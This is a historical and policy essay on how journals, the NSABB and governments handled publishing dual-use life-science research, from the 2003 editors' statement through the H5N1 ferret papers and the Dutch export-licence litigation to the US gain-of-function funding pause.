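The American Society for Microbiology urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring editors, scientists, security experts and officials together, and they met at an open workshop in Washington on 9 January 2003. The next day a smaller group of editors, authors and officials met separately and drafted the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), which they announced in Denver in mid-February. The National Academies later mistakenly dated the statement to 2004.

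The signatories agreed that some information is too risky to publish, "although we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". They then made four commitments:

- to publish work of high quality in enough detail for others to reproduce it
- to deal responsibly with papers that raise safety or security issues, and to get better at spotting them
- to consider what kind of review such papers need, with some journals promising to set up a procedure soon
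- to modify a paper, or not publish it, when an editor concludes that the potential harm outweighs the potential benefit to society

The promise to publish enough detail to reproduce experiments conflicts with the promise to modify dangerous papers, because the details a colleague needs to repeat an experiment are the ones an editor would cut. The signatories did not say how to choose between the two. They set no threshold for harm, did not require editors to consult a security specialist, and created no appeal for authors or officials who disagreed. They described their work as the outcome of a preliminary discussion, but no journal-wide standard followed. In 2017, the National Academies found that there were still no agreed guidelines on when to modify or withhold a paper.

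The 32 signatories included three federal officials, two people from security policy, and a librarian who ran the American Library Association's office for intellectual freedom, though later accounts often describe the group as journal editors. Wimmer and Rosengard, whose papers had helped cause the dispute, also signed, as did Gerald Fink, who was leading the National Research Council's study of the same problem. The group therefore had first-hand knowledge, but several members were helping to write rules that others might have used to judge those members' past decisions.

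The motive was also partly self-protection. Michael Hagmann reported that some people saw the statement as "a pre-emptive strike" against heavy-handed regulation. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes similar warnings from George Poste, who chaired a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism and signed the statement. Poste wanted biology to "lose its innocence" and feared that others would impose harsh controls if biologists did nothing. The scientists at Asilomar had united for much the same reason.

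### The Fink report

Fink's committee released its report in late 2003, and the National Academies Press published it in 2004. It proposed checks from the planning of an experiment to the publication of its results. The committee listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", which scientists would need to discuss before doing them or publishing them in full. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
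- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or make a harmless microbe cause disease
- help a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape detection or diagnosis
- make it possible to use a biological agent or toxin as a weapon

The list covered only microbes and their toxins, and the committee expected that others would have to widen it. An experiment on the list could still go ahead, but a local biosafety committee would review it first, whoever was paying for it, and would refer difficult cases to the NIH committee that had overseen recombinant DNA research since the 1970s. The list's seven classes resemble the outcomes in the US Government's 2026 definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

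The committee wanted publication to remain voluntary. It thought that only people with scientific training could weigh a finding's risks and benefits, and that they had to do so case by case because nobody could draw a clear line in a regulation. It also feared the government's growing use of the label "sensitive but unclassified". A category this vague might scare scientists away from biodefence, which the committee believed was a greater danger than the accidental publication of a harmful result. It did not try to quantify either risk.

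Biologists work all over the world, so American limits on publication would mostly hold back American research unless other countries adopted them too. The mousepox researchers, for instance, could have chosen an Australian or European journal.

The Fink report also explains why methods from other fields would not transfer well to biology. Making a nuclear bomb requires scarce material as well as knowledge, and few civilians need to know how to design one. In biology, the same basic science serves both medicine and weapons. Cryptographers had accepted voluntary review by the NSA, but their leading journal published only about 20 papers a year, and conferences added about 125. The American Society for Microbiology alone published 6,000 papers a year in 11 journals, and there were an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 life-science journals worldwide. Biologists also lacked the long experience with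 security agencies that nuclear physicists and cryptographers had.

These are good arguments against having a government censor read every paper, but weaker ones for leaving the decision to scientists. The number of papers makes screening hard for editors too, even if they share the work among thousands of journals. Judging a paper requires scientific training, but it also requires knowledge that the committee admitted most biologists did not have. The committee wrote that few life scientists had any direct experience with biological weapons, and that expertise in one field may not be enough to see what a result means in another. It therefore recommended educating scientists, who it said had a moral duty to take reasonable steps against misuse, and creating a national board where they could meet security experts.

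### A board that could only advise

The committee proposed a National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense, which the government chartered in March 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board has up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, infectious disease, public health, plant and animal health, biosafety, law enforcement, national security and scientific publishing. Federal agencies also send nonvoting members. The board brought security expertise into the discussion, but its published list of fields includes no seat for a lay member.

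Fink's committee had considered making the board independent of the government. It worried that scientists would not trust an official body, but it chose the Department of Health and Human Services because a board there could reach senior decision-makers. The committee also wanted the board to discuss some matters in private and, when asked, to advise on particular manuscripts. A board that saw unpublished findings could warn the government to start work on a defence.

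The board could not require anyone to send it a paper, or stop or change the papers it saw. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) point out in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* that authors and editors still made the final decision.

### Two decisions in 2005

In an early case, *PNAS* had already accepted a paper modeling an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin when the health department opposed publication, as Satyanarayana (2011) recounts in *Dual dual-use research of concern*. The Council of the National Academy of Sciences decided to go ahead. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, suggested in an accompanying commentary that the NSABB use the affair as a case study.

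The council was more detached from the paper than its authors were, and it heard the government's objections before deciding. But the Academy publishes *PNAS*, so it was judging its own journal's decision. The government could object but not block publication, and its objections only delayed the paper.

The other paper described how researchers had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 40 million people. This time people noticed the problem during peer review at *Science*. The journal urged the authors to consult the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and the NIH office that handled biotechnology policy. All three were health bodies, and the infectious disease institute was also distributing much of the new biodefence money. The health secretary's office then raised its own concerns and asked the NSABB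 for advice.

The board voted unanimously for publication because it thought the scientific benefit outweighed the risk. It also suggested changes to the text. *Science* published the paper with an editorial on biosecurity but did not make the changes. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that he would "have published the paper even if the NSABB had voted otherwise".

Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that a leading editor was willing to ignore an expert warning of grave danger. The board had given no such warning, so nobody knows how Kennedy would have responded to one. But his remark does show that, although the board's approval gave *Science* useful support, its disapproval would have had no force unless Kennedy changed his mind.

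Outsiders got involved earlier with the influenza paper than with the milk paper, and they could consult a standing board, the NSABB. In both cases, the journal's side made the final decision and published the paper without the changes outsiders wanted. Two cases are too few to show that editors would always do this, and the NSABB's support makes the influenza decision easier to defend.

### How often journals found a problem

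Journals flagged very few papers in these years and rejected none on security grounds. Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, collected most of the figures. Satyanarayana, who edited the *Indian Journal of Medical Research*, gives others from a talk on the Nature journals' experience in 2008.

| Who screened | Period | Submissions | Flagged | Refused over security | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
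| American Society for Microbiology journals | After the 2003 statement | 16,000 (a sample) | 3 | 0 | Rappert |
| Nature group, biology papers | 2004 or 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 | Rappert; Satyanarayana |
| *Science* and *PNAS* | Up to 2008 | Not given | About one a year | 0 | Satyanarayana |
| Wellcome Trust, grant proposals | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | 0 | Rappert |
| Wellcome Trust, grant applications | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 | Rappert |

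The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, turned down both applications it flagged after 2009, but on grounds of scientific quality. The Nature group flagged about one biology paper in 2,600. The microbiology journals sent about one in 5,300 for extra security review, even though they specialise in microbes and might be expected to see more dangerous work. With only three papers, this difference could be chance, and the two publishers may have defined a flag differently. It could also be partly because editors differed in how readily they flagged papers.

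Later figures are similar. Bezuidenhout and Morrison (2016), in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, found that a considerable number of journals had added a security review, but knew of none that had rejected a paper for security reasons. The figures that *Nature* and the microbiology society gave the National Academies for the mid-2010s also included no such rejections. According to an undated *Biorisk Management Case Study*, the society's journals now screen manuscripts with software that searches for worrying words, including the names of listed agents, and staff also go through a set of questions by hand. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. The society's journals have never rejected or redacted a paper over such concerns, though they have published some with an editorial.

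There is no good count of how many journals had a policy in the 2000s. The 2003 statement involved the editors of 23 journals, according to Bezuidenhout and Morrison, out of at least 10,000 in the life sciences. Others joined later, but Satyanarayana wrote in 2011 that journals in Russia, China and India had no such policies. The 23 included some of the most prominent journals, where an author with a striking result would probably submit it first. If those journals resisted, the author could still try thousands of others.

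Evidence on what researchers knew is also thin. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that most biologists were unaware of the debate and took no part in it. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that scientists had largely ignored dual use until the dispute over bird flu. Rappert lists the World Medical Association, the Royal Society and the Red Cross among the many bodies that called for more education. These are informed judgements rather than survey results, but they come from many sources, none of which found widespread awareness.

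### Little danger or little recognition

The low counts could mean that dangerous papers are rare. The NSABB expected few cases when it wrote its proposals in 2007. Journals with experts on hand, including former board members, also found very few. Published papers stay open to inspection, so critics should have found some dangerous ones if editors had missed many. But Rappert observes that people kept citing the same few experiments. The director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases reportedly said that NIH had never looked back at a project and decided that it should not have funded or published it, although he was judging his own agency's record.

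But critics may not reliably report what editors miss. A security specialist who spots a dangerous detail in an obscure paper has good reason to keep quiet, because pointing it out would draw attention to it. Henderson's remark about blueprints in open journals suggests that experts did see such papers and the field had come to regard them as normal. The large increase in biodefence spending should also have produced more worrying results, and Rappert finds it remarkable that so few turned up.

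The mousepox paper is the clearest evidence that reviewers and editors could fail to recognize dangerous research. They raised no security concern about the paper, and within a year it was the standard example of such research. Its authors had seen the danger and consulted others, but if they hadn't, the journal's process would have missed it. The journal did not yet have the procedures that followed the 2003 statement. Two years after the statement, reviewers of the 1918 influenza paper did notice a risk, but that virus was famous, so the risk was easier to spot than it would have been in a less obvious finding.

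Refusals need to be considered separately from flags, because somebody had already recognised the danger in a flagged paper. The Nature group passed all 28 of its flagged papers, but 28 is a small number. Editors who refused an average of one flagged paper in ten would still accept 28 in a row about one time in twenty. The record across journals is stronger evidence. It suggests that either the flagged papers were worth publishing or editors almost always gave the benefits more weight than the harms. Rappert notes that the procedures called for comparing future benefits with future harms but did not explain how.

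A low count of flagged papers could mean that dangerous papers were rare or that they went unrecognised. To find out which, independent specialists would have to reread a sample of the papers that editors had passed without comment, and none of these counts includes such a check. On balance, the evidence supports both explanations in part. Papers as worrying as the mousepox one were probably rare, since even hostile readers named few, but the system depended on people who mostly had not learned to recognise them.

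The NSABB's 2007 *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual-Use Life Sciences Research* would also have let the lead researcher decide whether a project counted as dual-use research of concern. The institution would review the project's risks only after that decision, which the board did not expect to take the researcher much time. By late 2011, two administrations had not officially responded to the proposal.

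## 2011 to 2012: the bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told an influenza conference in Malta that his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. *Science* published the details nine months later. In the meantime the NSABB advised against printing them and then reversed its advice, the World Health Organization (WHO) called a meeting about them, and the Dutch government told Fouchier he needed an export licence to publish.

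### The findings

The virus was a form of H5N1, which circulates among birds and sometimes infects people who handle them. By February 2012 WHO had counted 584 human cases and 345 deaths, according to AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012). H5N1 did not pass easily between people, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. Flu researchers commonly use ferrets to study how a virus might spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had independently made another modified virus that ferrets could catch through the air, and described it in a second paper.

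If H5N1 could become a pandemic virus on its own, governments had reason to spend more on vaccines and on tracking it. Health agencies might also check wild viruses for the mutations the two teams had found.

Fouchier's virus seemed more dangerous than Kawaoka's, though accounts of it differed. Kawaoka's did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 briefing for the US Congress, Fouchier's virus caused milder disease than ordinary seasonal flu. But the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, had told the lower house of parliament in a letter that it was still highly virulent (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, 2012). The NSABB later split over the same question.

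Before Fouchier's project began, NIH and the US health department reviewed the proposal with outside experts, and the Dutch environment ministry issued a permit after checking that the work would be safe for people and the environment. Schippers told parliament that the ministry had not considered whether the research, or its publication, was desirable.

Fouchier had advised on the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct of 2007. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop the code, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had used it when he started the project and was convinced he was complying with it. He added that such a code makes people think about a problem but doesn't establish whether a particular experiment is acceptable. The Fink committee had hoped that educating scientists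 would help, but Fouchier was better informed than most and the dispute still occurred.

NIH funded both studies, so it could have attached conditions to them. But according to the Congressional Research Service, NIH did not realise what the results could be used for until the teams submitted their manuscripts. By then it was too late to prevent the findings by refusing funding.

### December: the advice to redact

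Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, in the United States, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, in Britain. The US health department asked the NSABB to review both. The board had supported full publication of the 1918 influenza paper six years earlier, but this time its members unanimously advised redaction, which the board had never done before. It announced this advice on 20 December 2011.

The board said in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that it wanted health agencies to learn that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, without giving anyone the means to make one. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the board also feared that full papers would prompt more laboratories to work on such viruses, and that one of them might have an accident. The board also asked the government to set up restricted access to the missing details for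 scientists and health officials.

The department accepted this advice, although it had no authority over either journal. Donald Kennedy had said in 2005 that he would have published the 1918 paper whatever the board thought. But his successor at *Science*, Bruce Alberts, and Philip Campbell of *Nature* agreed in principle to redact the bird flu papers if the US government found a way to get the full versions to those who needed them. The authors agreed under protest. Tu suggests in *Between Publishing and Perishing* that NIH's control of research money left researchers and journals with little leverage to refuse. That is plausible for the researchers, but less so for the journals, which do not depend on NIH grants.

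Ten experts responded in *Nature* in January. In *The fight over flu*, Fouchier, Steinbruner and Ab Osterhaus, who led the Rotterdam research group, wanted an international group to take over from the American board. Fouchier and Osterhaus objected that one country was dominating a decision that affected scientists and health officials everywhere, including where people were dying of H5N1. This was a fair point about who had the right to decide, and it would have applied equally if the board had recommended publication.

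Not everyone from those places wanted the papers published in full. Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, where the first human outbreak occurred, supported redaction because it might allow time to stockpile drugs and vaccines. He wanted laboratory directors in WHO's flu network to receive the key data under a confidentiality agreement. Donald Henderson, who had seen no reason to suppress the mousepox paper, also opposed publishing what he called a blueprint.

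Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester, also writing in *The fight over flu*, were more worried about accidents. They counted three documented escapes in a little over 300 laboratory-years of work on dangerous pathogens that were not circulating in people, or about 1% per laboratory per year. At that rate, the 42 laboratories they had identified would together have a 34% chance of at least one escape each year. Three escapes are too few for a precise estimate, and all three involved the SARS virus. But the calculation shows why the number of laboratories mattered, and redaction would at least have made it harder for new ones to start similar work.

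On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and about 40 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. US government agencies joined the pause, which lasted until January 2013. The biologists' pause of 1974 had come before the experiments that worried people, but this one began after two teams had their results. It prevented new findings for a year but did not address whether the two existing papers should be published.

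### February: the meeting in Geneva

The Dutch and US governments asked WHO to help, and it invited 22 people to Geneva for 16 and 17 February. In its notice, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2012), WHO described a technical meeting of people with "direct involvement or knowledge". The participants included Fouchier and Kawaoka; Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded them; Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB; and editors from both journals. Most of the others were flu researchers or public health specialists, though Tu mentions one bioethicist.

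The participants favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety. They also extended the research pause. Keiji Fukuda of WHO told reporters that they agreed on every major point except full publication, which Keim and Fauci did not support (CIDRAP News, *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, 2012). All agreed, however, that nobody could quickly set up a system for redacted papers.

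Critics said the group was bound to reach this conclusion. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the heavy involvement of scientists and WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement on sharing virus samples had weighted the group against restrictions. He said that how much safety is enough is "a values question for society" and not one for experts with a stake in the answer. David Fidler, an expert in international law at Indiana University, pointed out that the meeting had not examined the overall risks and benefits of such research or how to oversee it in future.

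The criticism reached the Dutch parliament on 8 March. In the debate, transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012), a member named Gerbrands complained that the group had too many virologists, including Fouchier and his boss Osterhaus, and few if any security experts. She wanted to postpone publication until specialists in security and weapons control had given advice.

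The officials mostly conceded the point about membership. Schippers agreed that the participants had been flu and public health experts, and said their task had been to judge the findings' value for health. Security specialists would have to assess the risks before anyone decided on publication, and the Dutch foreign minister was trying to arrange a meeting for them. Fukuda said Geneva was only a first step and later meetings would have wider participation. Fouchier also told AFP that the group had been influenza experts and that "we need to consult with the broader scientific community".

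WHO planned its next meeting for midsummer. Both papers were in print by then, so a wider group could help only with future cases.

Gerbrands and Sandman had good reason not to treat the Geneva meeting as an independent judgement on publication. Two of the 22 participants were deciding about their own papers, and others worked in the same field. But the meeting's finding about redaction deserves more weight, because Keim agreed with it even though his own board had proposed redaction.

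### Why nobody built restricted access

The Geneva meeting had used restricted access on a small scale. Because Dutch officials treated the details of Fouchier's work as an export, the researchers needed a licence to discuss them there. Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for export licences, told parliament that the licence covered 19 people, identified by name and position. Any written information had to be collected at the end, and a Dutch official watched. These precautions were manageable with 19 people in one room, but the redacted papers might have had hundreds of eligible readers around the world.

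The first obstacle was that the Reagan directive, NSDD-189, offered no option between open publication and classification. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, admitted to a congressman that the government had never needed a system for restricting the results of such research, because the board had never before advised withholding any.

Export law made an informal arrangement risky as well. If the government requires a security review before publication, the work loses the exemption from export controls given to fundamental research. Researchers may then need a licence to send the information abroad, or even to show it to a foreign colleague in their own laboratory, which US law treats as a "deemed export". Violations can lead to fines or prison. Other countries have their own rules, so a reader approved by the US government might still have needed the Dutch government's permission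 to see Fouchier's details.

John Steinbruner, who directed a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, wanted an international committee under WHO to choose who could read the papers. Approved experts would read them only on a screen, and a database would record who had seen them and how they used the information. He did not want national security officials to dominate the process, because he expected them to judge people by citizenship and exclude scientists in some of the countries where a pandemic was most likely to begin.

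Steinbruner's plan required every country to accept the committee's authority, which he knew would take time, so he suggested a temporary committee for the two bird flu papers. He also acknowledged that the plan could not fully prevent misuse. Tu raised the case of Bruce Ivins, the US government anthrax researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 letters. Someone with his credentials would probably have qualified as a reader.

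Under the agreement that Sandman had mentioned, WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share samples of flu viruses and in return receive some of the benefits of the research. Countries that supplied samples might have seen a restricted paper as a broken promise and stopped sending them. This would have damaged the tracking of wild viruses, which was one of the main reasons for telling health agencies about the findings.

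The government also had very little time. The journals had planned to publish in mid-March, and many flu researchers had already seen the manuscripts. The health department looked into a system for sharing the details but decided it was not feasible for these two papers.

The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal investment might overcome such problems. The government already stored restricted information and vetted scientists who wanted to work with certain pathogens, so the failure does not prove that restricted access can't work. The NSABB's earlier guidance had listed limits on distribution as an option for dangerous papers, but nobody had settled in advance the legal questions, who could read the papers or how to store them. A few weeks were not enough to settle all this while two papers were waiting.

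### March: the second vote

At the end of February the health department asked the NSABB to meet again. Its members met in private on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both manuscripts. They questioned the authors, heard from flu specialists, editors and health officials, saw unpublished data on the spread of H5N1, and received a classified security briefing. They then unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications.

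Both authors had revised their manuscripts since December and clarified their results. The majority of the board now concluded that neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly virulent and able to spread through the air between mammals. The board warned that it would have to reconsider if Fouchier added information that made such a virus possible.

New, unpublished data also suggested to most members that knowing about the changes could help health agencies track wild viruses and assess how dangerous they were. These members worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and become less willing to cooperate.

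The choices had also changed. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had essentially ruled out redaction, so members could recommend full publication or none. This makes the vote hard to compare with December's. A member who still thought redaction was best might have chosen full publication because suppressing the whole paper seemed worse. The board said that both papers still raised concerns about misuse, and it urged the government to build a system for controlled access because more dangerous findings would probably come soon.

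It is therefore unclear how much the new evidence persuaded the members and how much the loss of the middle option did. The Congressional Research Service notes that the board did not say how much weight it gave each consideration. In *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka told Butler and Ledford that the members had come to understand the health benefits better. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who opposed the research, said in the same article that the reversal was a practical decision, because much of the information was already public and the rest would probably have leaked.

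The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the virus as well as policy. They thought Fouchier's modified viruses appeared as virulent as the original strain, and that the paper could help someone misuse the work in the near future. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might not evolve as the laboratory ones did, health agencies could waste effort looking for the wrong changes, and the existing tracking system could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

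Eighteen people read the same manuscript and questioned its author, but they could not agree on how dangerous his virus was. More expertise might have narrowed their disagreement, but outsiders could not check either side's claims because some of the evidence was unpublished and some was secret.

### Osterholm's letter

One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, wrote to NIH on 12 April to complain about the meeting. The letter soon leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes it in detail, though Osterholm's own research centre publishes CIDRAP News. Osterholm wrote that the agenda and the choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had been looking for a way out of a difficult position and had not arranged a careful comparison of risks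 and benefits, but he did not allege a sinister motive.

Osterholm's most specific complaint was about the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work. They did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's decision would affect them too. He also objected to the absence of people who tracked H5N1 in the field. Some had told him that the new data would make little difference to their work unless they received much more money. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever attended, partly because it ignored the risk that irresponsible researchers would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

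Osterholm also thought the board had only postponed the problem. Fouchier had told the meeting about another unpublished result, and Osterholm expected it to raise the same questions when it arrived as a manuscript. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge on the board who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said the letter made "very valid points".

Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, answered it point by point on 25 April. *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that she denied anyone had designed the agenda to get a particular result. She said the board members had received a draft eight days before the meeting, and NIH could find no comments on it from Osterholm. He said he had recommended independent experts whom NIH did not invite, but she said NIH had received no such suggestions. She added that WHO's assistant director-general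 and a US Department of Agriculture official had represented people who track the virus, and that other members had found the security briefing thorough and helpful.

Patterson answered the complaint that no disinterested expert had spoken about repeating the work by saying that the board's own members were experts who could give impartial advice. This is the weakest part of her reply, because NIH had invited additional flu experts to inform the discussion, and she did not dispute that those who gave technical advice worked in the same field. Fukuda, WHO's assistant director-general, had presented the Geneva meeting's case for publication to the press, so he was hardly a neutral witness either.

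The idea that NIH wanted publication all along has less support. It had accepted the advice to redact in December, and Fauci had declined in Geneva to support full publication. Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper after hearing the same speakers, and a third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's. But NIH had funded both studies, ran the board that judged them and arranged its meeting, so even if its staff acted properly, they would have had trouble proving it.

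### The journals publish

*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) announced that Collins and the health secretary agreed with the board's new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Jim Sensenbrenner, a senior Republican on the House science committee, called the administration's handling of the papers "ad hoc, delayed, and inadequate".

The editors of *Nature* and *Science* held the papers for months, although no official could have ordered them to wait. *Nature* also commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and its editors stressed that outside recommendations did not bind them. Afterwards, *Nature* decided against redaction or restricted access in future, while the editors of *Science* still wanted an international system for sharing sensitive details.

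Because the board reversed itself, the editors never had to choose between its advice and the authors' wishes. They had promised to redact the papers only if the government created a way to share the details. The government did not, so the editors could have published both papers in full without breaking their promise, even if the board had not changed its advice.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. The American debate had surprised Dutch officials. In *Gain-of-Function Debate*, van der Bruggen (2015) told a meeting on the biological weapons treaty that they saw an export licence as their only instrument. H5N1 was on the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and the rules covered technology as well as the virus. Bleker therefore treated sending the methods to an American journal as an export. He provisionally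 took the same view of European journals, because people worldwide read them. A member of parliament remarked that on this reasoning Fouchier would need a licence to publish in a small-town Dutch newspaper.

The European rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that the argument was not entirely consistent, because Fouchier had said elsewhere that he wanted to help prevent and treat bird flu. Van der Bruggen also doubted whether much purely fundamental research was left in the life sciences. If officials read the exemption as narrowly as he did, they could demand a licence for many papers.

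The demand for a licence also came after Fouchier had discussed his results in Malta without one, and Dutch authorities told him that he might have broken the law. On 17 April he said that he would send his revised paper to *Science* without a permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He soon applied under protest, and the government granted the licence before the end of the month. *Science* published the paper in June.

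Of everyone who claimed a say in the two papers, only the Dutch government had the legal power to forbid one of them or could threaten an author with prison. Bleker told parliament that officials would weigh security, the risk of the information reaching the wrong people, scientific freedom and public health. These are sensible criteria, but civil servants applied them in private. Because the government gave permission, the case does not show whether a refusal would have worked when the manuscript was already circulating abroad.

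Erasmus Medical Center went to court because it wanted a ruling on the principle. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the government. According to DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013), the judges held that publishing without a licence would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons. Fouchier said he was "stunned", and the medical centre appealed.

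In the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. It decided that Erasmus, having asked for a licence and received one, had no case, so the Haarlem court should never have heard the matter. The judges did not say whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence or whether the research was fundamental, but Dutch officials believed the proceedings had vindicated them.

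Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that researchers generally assumed they still had to apply for a licence. A scientist who objected would have to go to court before applying or after a refusal, and might then wait years to publish.

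## 2012 to 2018: new funding rules, a withheld sequence and the horsepox paper

On 29 March 2012, as the NSABB met to reconsider the bird flu papers, the White House issued a policy meant to identify such research when scientists applied for funding, long before they submitted a paper to a journal. Officials had just learned that they could do little about a finished paper, but they could refuse a grant, and over the next six years they wrote several sets of rules about when to do so. Those rules did not cover the research behind the 2018 horsepox paper, because a private company had paid for it and a Canadian university had carried it out.

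### From the manuscript to the grant

In Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), Ken Berns, a geneticist on the NSABB, welcomed the change. He said the board had worried about leaving the question until a team submitted its paper. Journals were not ready to deal with it then. Holtcamp describes a survey by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues of a random sample of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7%, or about a dozen, had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

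The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) put funding agencies in charge of oversight. They had to search their current and proposed projects for work with any of 15 agents and toxins, including H5N1, that might produce one of seven effects similar to those on the Fink committee's list. Agency staff then decided whether a project was dual-use research of concern and, if so, drew up a plan with the researcher to reduce the risk. The plan could cover how and when the team would announce its results. If no plan seemed good enough, the agency could withhold or end the funding, classify the research, or request "voluntary redaction". Unless the agency classified the work, the authors still decided what to publish. The policy did not apply to research that the government did not fund.

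Two screening exercises that Holtcamp cites suggest that reviews would take less time and money than some scientists feared. One flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress reports as having dual-use potential. The other flagged 1.6% of 734 projects registered with a biosafety committee, and closer inspection found none whose results someone could readily use to harm the public.

In September 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made universities partly responsible for judging whether research was of concern. The policy, announced in OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), required the lead researcher to refer any work with a listed agent to a university committee of at least five people, and to say whether any of the seven effects applied. The committee then decided whether the work was of concern. If it was, the university had 90 days to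 send the funder a draft plan, and the work could not go ahead until an approved plan was in place. The policy encouraged institutions without federal money for life-science research to do the same, but did not require it.

OSTP had asked for comments on a draft and received 38. Universities, hospitals and other research institutions sent 20, professional associations sent six, a citizens' group sent one, and private citizens sent 11, eight of whom said they were scientists. Under the draft, researchers would have reported only which agents they used. Most who commented on this point wanted researchers to judge the likely effects too. Four commenters objected that such judgements were subjective and that researchers lacked the expertise, but OSTP agreed with the majority. It also dropped the idea that universities might review proposals before submitting them, after several commenters said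 this would waste effort because most proposals never get funded.

Many commenters also questioned whether the committees would recognise a dangerous project. Ron Atlas, a microbiologist who had helped write the Fink report, had told Holtcamp that the existing biosafety committees "don't think about dual use, just biosafety". OSTP let universities use those committees anyway, provided some members understood biosecurity. According to Newsday, experts complained that the policy did not deal with gain-of-function research.

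### The funding pause

In the summer of 2014, several federal laboratories had accidents with pathogens. None involved gain-of-function experiments, but on 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. SARS and MERS are respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses, and neither virus was on the list of 15 agents. Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told Scientific American, in *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, that the pause was "really excellent news".

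The pause was only partly compulsory. In an FAQ that November, the U.S. Government said contract work had stopped, while researchers with existing grants were pausing voluntarily. Officials asked privately funded scientists to pause too. NIH first identified 18 projects and wrote to ask their leaders to assess whether the pause applied. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

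NIH was judging research it had chosen to fund. An NSABB working group later reviewed how NIH's infectious disease institute had handled this and called the process rigorous. The institute had read the rules broadly and at first paused more projects than it needed to. But the working group noted that the institute's reviewers lacked the legal, ethical and national security expertise available elsewhere in the health department.

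Officials expected the pause to last less than a year while the NSABB and the National Academies considered what should replace it, but the pause lasted more than three years. The NSABB Working Group's draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. The full board met to finalise the draft on 24 May, according to the NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016). The draft also stated that officials had "no authority to mandate redaction, restriction, or classification" of a finished manuscript unless the government owned or controlled the publication. Paying for research with a grant does not make the results government property. Officials can, however, order an inventor's patent application kept secret if disclosure would harm national security.

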